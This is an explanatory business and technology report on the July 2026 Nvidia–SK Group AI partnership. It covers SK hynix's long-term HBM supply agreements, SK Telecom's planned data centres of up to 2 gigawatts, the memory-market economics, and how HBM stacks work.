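# The $500 billion AI partnership between Nvidia and SK Group

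## What did Nvidia and SK Group agree in July 2026?

On Friday 24 July 2026 the American chip company Nvidia and the South Korean conglomerate SK Group signed letters of intent in San Francisco for a partnership in artificial intelligence (AI) that they value at more than $500 billion. Under the partnership, SK hynix, the group's memory maker, plans to supply Nvidia with memory chips over the long term and to develop new ones with it. SK Telecom, the group's telephone company, plans to build data centres in South Korea that could draw up to 2 gigawatts of power, and to fill them with Nvidia's computing systems. *SK Group and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership Across AI Factories and Next-Generation Memory* (NVIDIA, 2026), a joint press release, is the main source for these plans.

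Nvidia would pay SK hynix for memory, and SK Telecom would pay for Nvidia systems that already contain SK hynix memory. The companies gave the $500 billion as a single total for everything, not as a sum that one side has promised to pay the other. Converge Digest's *SK Group and NVIDIA Outline $500B-Plus AI Initiative* pointed out that they did not divide it among construction, equipment, memory and research.

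### The companies and what they make

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were first made for video games, but they now do most of the computing when companies train AI models or run them for users. Nvidia is the main seller of GPUs, and its 2026 generation of AI systems, Vera Rubin, combines central processors named Vera with GPUs named Rubin.

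SK Group is South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, with more than 175 affiliates and over 100,000 employees. Chey Tae-won (spelled Choi in some English-language reports) chairs the group, but its affiliates are separate companies, so a plan by "SK Group" means little until a particular affiliate adopts it. The two affiliates that matter here are very different businesses.

SK hynix makes memory chips. Its main product is DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It also makes flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The important kind of DRAM for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked vertically. The stack sits right beside the processor, so data travels a short distance over many parallel connections. A large language model consists of billions of numbers held in memory, which the GPU has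 to read over and over as it produces text. If the memory is slow, an expensive processor sits idle much of the time. The recent generations of HBM are HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E, and the July plan for the Korean data centres specifies HBM4.

SK Telecom (SKT) runs mobile and fixed-line networks and has a smaller data centre business. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.5 trillion won, or roughly $3.3 billion at the exchange rate used in Telecompaper's *SK Telecom swings to net profit in Q3* (2026), which reported the figure. SKT is large by most standards but small compared with the $500 billion plan it is part of.

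Nvidia calls the data centres "AI factories", meaning data centres built specifically to train and run AI models. Their "product" is tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that these models read and write. Nvidia uses "AI cloud" for a group of AI factories whose operator rents out GPU computing to customers. This difference matters for the dates below. DSX, a name that recurs in the companies' statements, is Nvidia's blueprint and software for designing and operating an AI factory.

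The industry measures such sites by electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. No one has published a GPU count for SK Telecom's 2-gigawatt project, but two figures from the same week allow rough estimates. In its running account of the summit, NVIDIA equated 200 megawatts (a fifth of a gigawatt) at another Korean site with roughly 100,000 GPUs, which would mean about a million GPUs for 2 gigawatts. A South Korean official spoke of 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs for a set of planned projects, which would mean about 800,000.

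On 24 July the companies signed letters of intent, which state what the parties plan to agree and usually do not oblige them to buy, sell or build anything. Some newspapers' photo captions called the same paper a memorandum of understanding among SK hynix, SK Telecom and Nvidia, which is a similar kind of document. This report also refers to long-term agreements, which are supply contracts lasting several years, here between a memory maker and a large customer.

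### The terms in the joint release

The release is short and omits most of what a reader would want to know about a deal of this size. The table shows what the companies wrote alongside what they left out.

| Part | What the companies plan | Who does it | By when | What they left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole partnership | AI infrastructure, from data centres to memory supply, worth over $500 billion | SK Group and Nvidia | No end date | Duration; breakdown of the total; who pays for what |
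| Data centres | An AI cloud of up to 2 gigawatts in South Korea, on the DSX design, with Vera Rubin systems and HBM4 | SK Telecom builds; Nvidia provides the technology | First AI factory in 2027; no date for the rest | Sites; size of the first factory; number and price of GPUs; funding; power supply |
| Memory supply | A stable, long-term supply of next-generation AI memory | SK hynix sells; Nvidia buys | "Long-term", with no number of years | Volumes; prices; minimum purchases |
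| Memory development | Joint development and tuning of new AI memory, including HBM | SK hynix and Nvidia | No dates | Specific products; budgets |

The 2 gigawatts in the data-centre row, its only hard number, is safer to read as a maximum. In the subtitle of their release, the companies wrote of an AI factory of "up to 2 Gigawatts", but they dropped "up to" in the summary and body, where they wrote of a 2-gigawatt AI factory and a "2-gigawatt-scale" AI cloud. SK's own account, as relayed in The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership*, gives a maximum capacity of 2 gigawatts, and the South Korean president's office also used "up to". SK Telecom could build half a gigawatt and still be within the subtitle's wording.

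The companies plan to bring the first AI factory online in 2027, but they gave no year for the full 2 gigawatts. Nellis, Yang and Kim made this distinction in a short Reuters report on the deal. Cherney and Yang (2026), in a longer Reuters story on the summit, wrote that the whole 2-gigawatt data centre is due online in 2027, but nothing in the release supports that.

SK Telecom has since given a later date for its biggest sites. On its earnings call of 4 November 2026, its finance chief said that SK Hyper, the subsidiary it set up in July to develop gigawatt-scale AI data centres, aims to start running them in phases from the second half of 2029 (안, 2026). The two dates may be compatible, because a first, much smaller AI factory could conceivably open in 2027 at a site like the 100-megawatt centre that another subsidiary, SK Horizon, is building in the city of Ulsan. This is a guess, because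 the companies did not say in July where the first factory would stand or how big it would be.

Kim Yong-beom, President Lee Jae-myung's chief of staff for policy, gave some of the details missing from the table when he briefed reporters after the summit. The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee's three flagship megaprojects into global investment* has the fullest account of what he said. He described SK's memory deals with Nvidia and other companies as five-year purchase agreements, in effect advance orders, and said Nvidia would give SK Telecom priority access to Vera Rubin systems. The joint release mentions neither the five-year term nor the priority access. The five-year term is plausible, because Kim was in a position to know and Chey also spoke that day of Nvidia's memory needs over the next five years. But Kim was describing other people's agreements, and he spoke of "contracts"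 where the companies had announced letters of intent.

He also stressed, "This is not an investment," but some of the press reported it as one. Kim (2026), in *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA*, wrote that SK Group would invest over $500 billion in infrastructure with Nvidia. The companies' own wording does not support this. They announced "plans for a $500-billion-plus comprehensive partnership", a phrase broad enough to cover chip sales as well as construction. Tom's Hardware ran *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* (Shilov, 2026) with the tagline "A lot of money, little to no details."

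### How the deal grew

Much of what Nvidia and SK Group signed in July was already public. They had announced a first data-centre plan nine months earlier and most of the partnership's current structure in June.

The first step came on 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. NVIDIA (2025) announced in *NVIDIA and SK Group Build AI Factory to Drive Korea's Manufacturing and Digital Transformation* that SK Group was building an AI factory with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs and planned to complete the first phase by late 2027. The main users were to be SK companies, including SK hynix and SK Telecom. SK hynix wanted to simulate chip designs, build digital replicas of its plants and give AI agents to more than 40,000 employees. Outside organisations would also be able to rent GPUs. Nvidia and SK said they were working together on HBM too,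 but did not mention a supply contract.

In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent several days in Seoul, and the companies published two announcements dated 7 June. The first, *NVIDIA and SK hynix Announce Multiyear Technology Partnership to Advance Memory for AI Factories* (NVIDIA, 2026), set out a plan to jointly develop memory for four Nvidia product lines: Vera Rubin systems, the standalone Vera processor, personal computers with the RTX Spark chip, and Jetson Thor computers for robots. The agreement also "supports supply", in the companies' words, because advanced memory takes a long time to develop and a lot of capital to make. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia would get the memory it needs from a major supplier, and SK hynix would have predictable sales.

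The second June announcement was about data centres. NVIDIA (2026) reported in *SK Telecom and NVIDIA Build AI Infrastructure to Power Korea's AI Innovation* that SK Telecom planned a "gigawatt-scale" AI cloud in Korea on the DSX design, with the first AI factory to come online in 2027. The customers had changed since October to companies and industries across Korea, with a hope of expanding into the rest of Asia later. SK Telecom would also join Nvidia's partner programme for cloud operators, and the two groups would jointly research the design of future AI factories.

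Huang and Chey presented the two June announcements as a single partnership when they met reporters at SK's headquarters. Nam (2026), in *SK, Nvidia form 'long-term' partnership for chip design, AI infrastructure*, quoted Huang as saying "We are securing a long-term agreement" and calling SK hynix Nvidia's largest memory partner, now and in future. Chey said the relationship had begun with SK hynix's memory and now included the whole group. Huang also linked the two parts of the partnership, saying that SK hynix's factories would produce the most advanced technology and SK Telecom would use it.

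In early July, before the summit, SK Telecom expanded its plans, announcing that it was pursuing 15 gigawatts of AI data centres in phases, in Ulsan and other regions of Korea. SK Group and Nvidia did not mention this larger plan in their joint release later that month, so it is unclear whether the 2 gigawatts are part of it.

Set against all this, the July letters added less than the headline suggests, though what they added matters:

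- The price tag was new. Neither June announcement put a dollar value on anything.
- So was the size of the data-centre project in Nvidia's announcements. "Gigawatt-scale" in June became up to 2 gigawatts in July, even though the companies wrote of the 2-gigawatt cloud as a plan they had "recently announced".
- The parties put the memory part and the data-centre part under one signed framework, where June had two separate announcements.
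- The list of intended customers grew again. The release opens with global demand for computing, and names the Asia-Pacific region as the market that the two companies want to serve together.

The hardware also changed slightly. In June, Nam said the first factory would run on both Vera Rubin and Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs. By July, the companies named only Vera Rubin.

The memory supply was hardly new. The companies called it a "follow-up measure" to their existing technical partnership, and Huang had spoken of a long-term agreement seven weeks before. In July, SK hynix and Nvidia restated the arrangement in firmer language (Nvidia would now "secure a stable supply") and counted an undisclosed amount of it towards a total. The data-centre plan grew far more. By the rough GPU ratios above, 2 gigawatts would hold sixteen to twenty times as many GPUs as the 50,000 that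 SK planned in October 2025. The October factory, the "first AI factory" of June and the one in the July release could be the same building, since all three have a 2027 date, but no one has said whether they are.

### The summit in San Francisco

The signing was part of a day of events organised by the South Korean government. President Lee stopped in San Francisco at the start of a trip to South America and hosted the AI Summit there, at a venue called The Midway. The guests included Huang, the heads of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and of the chip company Broadcom, and the leaders of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and the internet company NAVER. Lee met Huang separately before the summit. The Korea Times' *Nvidia chief says will announce $500 bil. partnership with SK Group* (2026) reports that Huang told him about the $500 billion partnership at that meeting. Lee later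 watched Chey and Huang sign, according to a photo caption in Kim's *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic* (2026).

Lee was promoting three "megaprojects" that his government had presented in June, for semiconductor production, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots, vehicles and machines). The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) puts their total size at over 4,000 trillion won ($2.73 trillion), while Cherney and Yang put it at more than $576 billion. At the summit Lee read out a "San Francisco AI Declaration", promising to make South Korea an irreplaceable part of the world's AI supply chain. Kim Yong-beom said the visit was meant to show that the megaprojects had foreign partners. The SK deal served that purpose best because it was the largest.

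The same official put the day's chip partnerships at $950 billion in total. Of this, $200 billion comes from a memorandum under which Samsung is to supply Broadcom with memory and manufacture chips for it through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*). The other $750 billion is for SK, and Nvidia accounts for more than $500 billion of it. SK's other partners that day were Microsoft, for server memory, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, for data centres.

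The government and SK gave conflicting accounts of what the $750 billion covers. Kim Yong-beom, for the government, described all of it as long-term memory supply and listed the data centres separately, by power and number of GPUs. SK said the $750 billion, and the Nvidia share within it, covered both data centres and memory. SK's account deserves more weight because it agrees with the company's joint release with Nvidia.

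Nvidia announced a second Korean data-centre deal on the same day. *NAVER, NVIDIA and Brookfield to Expand Korea's National AI Factory Infrastructure Buildout* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a plan to enlarge an AI factory at NAVER's data centre in the city of Sejong from 55 megawatts to 200 megawatts by 2028. Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion in NAVER, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield has signed a nonbinding term sheet for up to $9 billion, and NAVER will cover the rest. Nvidia will invest only if NAVER first secures at least $9 billion of committed financing from elsewhere. This deal is not final either, but the announcement shows what would have to happen for it to go ahead. The companies published no equivalent details for SK Telecom's project, which is up to ten times as large.

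### Why each side wanted it

Nvidia cannot ship a Vera Rubin system without HBM, and the companies presented the agreement as a way to secure its supply of next-generation memory. At the summit, Huang called HBM a Korean invention and said Nvidia could not have invented its AI supercomputers without it. In the release, he emphasised Korea itself, which he said has "all the ingredients to become a global AI powerhouse", citing its networks, data centres, chip technology and heavy industry. A 2-gigawatt AI cloud would also be a very large order for Nvidia's own products, which he did not mention in the release.

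The agreement appeals to SK hynix because it secures a customer's commitment early. Memory plants are expensive and take years to build, and a maker that expands just before demand falls is left with capacity it cannot fill. The companies wrote only that the agreement lets SK hynix "expand the foundation for growth". Kim Yong-beom said more specifically that long-term contracts would let Korean chipmakers plan production with far greater stability.

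SK Telecom would get access to scarce systems and a way into a business that is growing faster than telephone service. Chey said in the release that competitiveness in AI depends on "how much intelligence we can produce" as well as on how well people use it. He wanted Korea to go from a leading adopter of AI to a hub for it.

Chey also defended the size of the plans. He told the summit that the figures might look overwhelming but reflected real demand, which was growing faster than anyone had expected. He said he would not be surprised if Huang came back and told him that Nvidia's projected memory needs for the next five years were too low. Chey sells memory, so he has a strong incentive to talk up demand. But he was speaking in front of his customer, and according to Nvidia's account of the event, Huang tells him "more chips" every time they have dinner.

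## What does the memory agreement commit each company to?

Any firm obligations between SK hynix and Nvidia come from a supply contract that neither company has published, not from the July letters. SK hynix described the general form of its long-term agreements (LTAs) on two earnings calls, and Nvidia discloses its total spending commitments to all suppliers. These disclosures indicate what kind of promises the two companies have probably made, but not how large they are.

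### Why memory makers sold by the quarter

Memory makers often used to agree prices and volumes for only one or two quarters at a time, according to *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례* (박, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. Ordinary DRAM from one maker can mostly replace DRAM from another, so buyers had little reason to commit to one supplier at a price that might look too high six months later. Makers also wanted to be free to charge more when memory was scarce.

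A memory factory takes far longer to build than those contracts lasted. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*, the company opened M15X, a new plant in Cheongju, ahead of schedule in 2025 after two years of construction, and only then began to bring in equipment. It expects the plant to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, about three years after construction began. Customers on six-month contracts could not tell SK hynix how much memory they would want that far ahead.

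So makers went largely by current prices when they decided whether to build. When a shortage raised prices, they all had the money and a reason to expand at once. Their new factories opened around the same time, sometimes after demand had slowed. By then they had spent most of what a factory costs, so they kept producing even as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Then they cut investment, and a few years later there was another shortage.

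Under a long-term agreement, a buyer promises to purchase part of a memory maker's output before the maker orders equipment. In return, the buyer gets a reserved share of a scarce product, which is very valuable to Nvidia at the moment. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and said that supply rather than demand was limiting growth to that figure.

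### The terms SK hynix has described

SK hynix first gave details on its 29 July call, five days after the signing in San Francisco. 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*, reported that the company had concluded agreements with just over ten customers. The agreements usually run for five years, and the pricing method depends on the customer and the product. Some include deposits or similar measures to ensure that the customer buys.

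On 28 October, SK hynix said that the price follows the market within a range agreed with the customer, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. It also said that the deposits were meant to turn customers' purchase plans into actual orders and shipments, and this time it did not limit them to "some" contracts. Some customers want contracts longer than five years, and the company is already discussing extensions with them.

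An example with **invented numbers** shows how such a contract would divide gains and losses. Suppose a customer agrees to buy 1,000 stacks of memory every quarter for five years. It pays the market price, but never less than $80 or more than $120 a stack. It also puts down a $200,000 deposit, which it loses if it stops buying.

| Market price per stack | Contract price | Buyer pays per quarter | Same stacks at market price | Result |
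|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | $80,000 | $60,000 | Seller receives $20,000 more than the market would pay |
| $100 | $100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | No difference |
| $150 | $120 | $120,000 | $150,000 | Buyer saves $30,000 |

The contract secures the volume, but it affects the price only when the market price moves outside the agreed range. The buyer accepts the risk of overpaying in a glut in return for protection from high prices in a shortage, while the seller gives up some revenue in a shortage in return for protection from low prices in a glut.

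The example assumes that the price stops at the edge of the range. That is the natural reading of SK hynix's description, but the company has not said so explicitly or disclosed the width of the ranges or the size of the deposits. A range from half the current price to double it would make the contract close to an ordinary sale at market prices with a reserved volume, while a range of 5% either way would make it close to a fixed-price contract. SK hynix said that the agreements support stable profits and still let it benefit when market prices and the value of its products rise. This suggests that the upper limits allow prices to rise a fair amount, although a seller talking to its shareholders would want to give that impression.

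SK hynix and its main customers apparently fix HBM prices about a year ahead, whatever the five-year agreements provide for. They have settled the volumes and prices of its 2027 HBM, according to 박's (2026) report on the October call, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. The company's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, added that the new prices would significantly narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM has lately been the more profitable of the two, so promising HBM to a customer like Nvidia has cost SK hynix profit it could have earned by using some of the same production capacity for DRAM.

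### How much SK hynix has sold in advance

By late October SK hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its total production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also said that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, and many headlines led with this claim. The claim includes volumes that SK hynix was still discussing with customers as well as those under contract, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

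The two claims also cover different products and periods. "More than half" refers to the company's whole capacity in two particular years, while "sold out" refers only to DRAM and HBM over three years. SK hynix gave no contracted share for 2029.

When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked what the agreements meant, SK hynix's management answered that the volumes under discussion came from customers' specific purchase plans and were very likely to turn into sales, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, an account of the call on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (董, 2026). That is plausible while memory is short. Customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could supply, so if one of them dropped out, another would presumably take its place. But these requests are weaker evidence of demand than contracts with deposits would be, because a buyer who expects to receive only part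 of an order has a reason to ask for too much and puts down no money by asking.

SK hynix plans to keep the contracted share of its capacity at a similar level in the longer term and to use the rest flexibly as the market changes, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. This makes sense for a seller when prices are rising, because the uncontracted part has no price cap.

SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by more than 25% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grew by only about 10%. Higher prices therefore accounted for much of its growth that quarter. Third-quarter revenue was 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion), more than four times what it had been a year earlier. Operating profit rose more than sevenfold over the same period to 83.3 trillion won, which Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of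 $62.8 bil*, put at $62.8 billion. That was 80% of revenue, an unusually high share for a manufacturer. Net profit was 39.8 trillion won, lower than operating profit mainly because SK hynix wrote down the value of investments and lost money on exchange rates.

Customers who negotiated a price range in 2026 did so when prices were near the top of a steep rise and they had few other suppliers to choose from. If SK hynix based the lower limits on current prices, it has protected very high margins for five years, and its customers will have a strong motive to renegotiate when memory becomes cheaper.

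### What is known of Nvidia's own contract

Accounts differ on how long Nvidia's contract lasts. In June, the companies wrote only that it was "multiyear". The next day, Huang told reporters in Seoul that the agreement was for two years or more, with opportunities to keep extending it. He also said Nvidia already bought billions of dollars' worth of memory a year from SK hynix. 박 reported the deal as a two-year long-term agreement, treating Huang's minimum as the full term. In July, Kim Yong-beom gave the length as five years.

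The accounts are consistent if the June agreement had a firm first period of about two years and the companies planned in July to extend it. Five years is also SK hynix's usual term, so Nvidia may have moved to the same kind of contract as other large customers. Neither company has confirmed this.

Nvidia is probably one of the 14, though this is not certain, because SK hynix would be unlikely to leave out a customer that calls it its largest memory partner. SK hynix described the 14 as major customers, including large cloud companies, and neither 권 nor 董 named Nvidia among them in reporting the call. The July letters are not evidence that Nvidia is included, because SK hynix counted only completed agreements.

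NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* put the company's supply commitments at $279 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, and described the increase as "primarily related to the procurement of memory". The quarter included the June agreement and the July letters, which came two days before it ended. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* counted the whole increase as memory, including the SK hynix deal, but Nvidia wrote only "primarily" and named no supplier. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, attributed the commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, Micron and SK hynix. SK hynix's share of the commitments is unknown.

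The timing of the payments suggests that Nvidia has not made firm promises to buy large amounts of memory for all five years of the agreement. Nvidia expected $92 billion of the $279 billion to fall in the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. That left only $12 billion for all later years. A five-year agreement signed in July 2026 would run until the middle of 2031, and firm promises on that scale should add up to far more than $12 billion after January 2029.

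As of late July, Nvidia's firm commitments to all its memory suppliers lasted about two and a half years. That is much closer to Huang's "two years or more" than to a binding five-year order. The later years of a five-year agreement may well be a plan, with volumes or prices to be settled nearer the time, in which case Nvidia would have no definite sum to report yet. Or Nvidia may have left the July arrangement out of the figure because it was only a letter of intent. Either way, much of what the two groups announced in San Francisco was not yet binding two days later.

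The total has since grown by $111 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put it at $390 billion in November, and *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) confirmed that these were supply commitments. An SK hynix contract could account for some of the increase, but Nvidia is also reserving other scarce inputs. On 17 November it announced larger commitments with companies that make the substrates on which chips sit, package the chips and assemble the finished systems. The whole increase therefore should not be attributed to memory, let alone to one memory supplier.

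Whatever the terms of its agreements, Nvidia still faces rising memory prices. Kress told analysts in August that the company faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and that prices would be higher still the following year. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the products) was 75% in the quarter to July. Kress expected it to fall to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover slightly as Nvidia raised its own prices to pass part of the cost on to customers. This is consistent with contracts that guarantee supply but let the price move with the market.

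### Will the contracts end boom and bust?

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, closed the October call by saying that the changing business environment mattered more than the record results. He argued that long-term contracts were making demand easier to foresee and profits more stable. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화"[종합]* took this to mean that contracts could reduce the swings in the company's results, because a maker can match its production and investment to what customers plan to buy. Hsiao (2026) was more careful, writing in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, that the old pattern was giving way "for now".

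The caution seems right, because nearly half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 may still be outside the long-term agreements, and contract prices also fall with the market until they reach the bottom of the range. Below that point, the agreements protect SK hynix only if customers keep paying more than the market price.

If the market price is $60 and the invented contract has three years left, a buyer that stays will overpay by $20,000 a quarter, or $240,000 in total. A buyer that leaves loses its $200,000 deposit but ends up $40,000 better off than if it stayed. With only two years left, the buyer would overpay by $160,000, so it would do better to stay. A deposit of this size would therefore keep a buyer in the contract through a short slump, but not through a long or deep one.

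The deposit works much less well if the buyer no longer needs the memory. If its own customers have stopped ordering and it cannot resell the stacks, staying in the contract would cost it the full $80,000 a quarter, or $960,000 over three years, against a deposit of $200,000. This is the more worrying case for SK hynix, because many of its large customers are buying for the same purpose. If spending on AI data centres fell sharply, many of the 14 would want to leave their contracts at about the same time, and there would be few other buyers for the memory.

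In a glut, a large customer would probably ask for a lower minimum price or later deliveries rather than abandon the contract. SK hynix would have reason to agree, because it hopes to sell the same customer the next generation of memory, which in Nvidia's case the two companies are developing together. The customer would also have reason to compromise, since it could lose its place in the queue in the next shortage. SK hynix would probably end up receiving more than the market price but less than the contract provides for, which would make a downturn milder without preventing it. The current agreements are too new to have been tested in a glut.

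SK hynix thinks a glut is some way off. It expects the shortage to last through 2030 because advanced memory is getting harder to make and new plants take years to build. It also argued on the October call that more factories do not automatically mean more supply, since HBM needs more production resources than ordinary memory and finer manufacturing processes no longer raise output as much as they once did. SK hynix has an interest in this forecast, but Nvidia, which would prefer cheaper memory, also expects the shortage to continue for some time. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028. SK hynix's forecast for 2028 to 2030 depends on demand. The company cited market researchers who expect the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year until 2030. If growth is slower, the shortage could end sooner.

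Investors also had doubts. Shortly before the October call, SK hynix's US flash-memory subsidiary, Solidigm, dropped plans to list its shares, which Kwak attributed to volatile markets and falling chip stocks. SK hynix's shares then rose almost 11% on the day of the results.

### How SK hynix plans to build without overbuilding

SK hynix protects itself against a glut mainly by building its factories in stages. M15X is nearly complete and will make HBM4, so there is little left to postpone there. The company can still adjust its plans for M17, another plant in Cheongju, and for the new cluster in Yongin, where it expects the first factory to increase output in 2027. At these sites, it is putting up the building shells earlier than planned, but it will open the clean rooms (the dust-free halls where the chips are made) in stages, and will install equipment and expand production according to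 demand.

This is a sensible way to divide the risk. The shell takes a long time to build but is relatively cheap, and most of the money goes on the equipment. With the shell already standing, SK hynix can respond to new orders perhaps a year or two sooner than if it started from bare ground. If orders stop coming, it is left with an empty building rather than idle machines. The long-term agreements help even if customers later renegotiate them, because a customer's request to change terms gives the company early warning of falling demand.

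Even so, SK hynix has said that its capital spending will be considerably higher in 2027 than in 2026. In late 2025 the market research firm TrendForce relayed a Korean news agency's report that the company aims to keep such spending at around a mid-30s percentage of sales, averaged over three years. If it still follows this rule, the limit rises when memory prices are high. At 35%, sales in the third quarter of 2025 would have supported about 9 trillion won of investment a quarter, and sales in the third quarter of 2026 would support about 37 trillion. The three-year average slows the effect, but a company that spends in proportion to its sales will tend to build most after prices have been high, as memory makers did before they had long-term contracts.

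SK hynix could at least survive a bad guess, because at the end of September it had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt. However, it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks.

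## What are Nvidia and SK hynix developing together?

In July the two companies promised to develop "next-generation AI memory solutions, including HBM", but they named no product. 권 (2026) wrote in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that they had agreed to develop HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations. SK hynix already mass-produces HBM4 and has sent customers samples of HBM4E. Much of the joint work therefore probably involves fitting known kinds of memory to Nvidia's next GPUs.

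### Why AI chips wait for data

A language model generates one token at a time. The numbers that make up a large model, called parameters, are far too many to fit in the processor, so the GPU must fetch them from HBM again for every token.

Two figures matter here: how much the memory holds, and how much data it can deliver each second, which is its bandwidth. On its product page, NVIDIA currently gives 288 gigabytes (GB) and 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) for one Rubin GPU. Suppose that a model has 200 billion parameters of one byte each, or 200 GB in all, and uses every one of them for every token. The most that a single user could get from this GPU is:

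19,200 GB per second ÷ 200 GB per token = **96 tokens per second**

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the parameters from memory. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 400 billion operations. The GPU can do up to 17.5 quadrillion operations a second, so it would need about 0.02 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 10 milliseconds for the reading. A GPU with twice the computing power and the same memory would still produce 96 tokens a second.

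Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once. The GPU then reads each parameter once and uses it for everybody's next token. But it also has to store separate intermediate results for each conversation and read them for every token. In the example, the model leaves only 88 GB for these results. Capacity therefore limits how many people the GPU can serve at once, and bandwidth limits how fast each of them gets an answer.

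Developers can also work around the limit by building models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and operators can spread a large model over many GPUs to combine their bandwidth. Both methods help a great deal, but faster memory remains just as useful.

### How an HBM stack works

SK hynix and its partners build an HBM stack roughly as follows:

1. SK hynix makes wafers of DRAM chips with thousands of narrow holes in the silicon, and fills the holes with metal. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, will carry data and power up and down the stack.
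2. It grinds each wafer from the back until it is extremely thin. A finished stack is less than about a millimetre high, according to 许, in *Hot Chips深度：HBM走向定制化与三维堆叠*, so the chips in a 12-layer stack must average less than 0.08 millimetres, thinner than most paper.
3. It places the DRAM chips on top of a different kind of chip, the base die, which passes data between the stack and the GPU. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next. SK hynix melts the bumps together and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, a method called mass reflow molded underfill.
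4. A packaging company mounts the finished stacks next to the GPU on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, as described in Tech Times' *Nvidia and SK Group Sign First Multi-Platform AI Alliance* (2026). An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many.

A Rubin GPU has eight of these stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. This matches Nvidia's product page, which gives a total of 12 Nvidia and HBM4 chips per GPU: eight stacks, two computing chips and two chips for input and output. Each stack must therefore hold 36 GB and deliver 2.4 TB/s, or about 9.4 billion bits a second over each of its 2,048 connections.

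Stacking also has drawbacks. The base die is one of the hottest parts, but the cooler sits on top of the stack, so the heat must pass through every layer of DRAM. The eight 12-layer stacks on a Rubin GPU contain 96 DRAM chips. At the Hot Chips conference in August, a designer at the memory maker Micron warned that one failed chip can affect the whole package. He cited data from Meta, which attributed about 17% of the unexpected interruptions in training its Llama 3 model to HBM.

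HBM also uses a lot of factory capacity. Memory analyst Jim Handy said a wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of standard DRAM. This is a large part of why SK hynix cannot simply switch more production to HBM when Nvidia asks for more.

### What changes when the companies design memory and GPU together

Up to HBM3E, GPU designers bought a nearly standard part. The standards body JEDEC published the specifications, and any maker whose stacks met them could be a supplier. Digital Today reported that from HBM4 on, memory makers use base dies designed for individual customers and no longer disclose key information about them. There is still a JEDEC standard, but it covers less of what Nvidia buys.

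The base die has become more important because companies have changed how they make it. In an older announcement, reposted by TechPowerUp, SK hynix said a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) would help produce its base dies from HBM4 onward, using a logic process, the kind used for processors. A base die made this way can hold much more circuitry than one made on a memory process, so it can take over some computing functions from the GPU. SK hynix calls memory whose base die does this "custom HBM".

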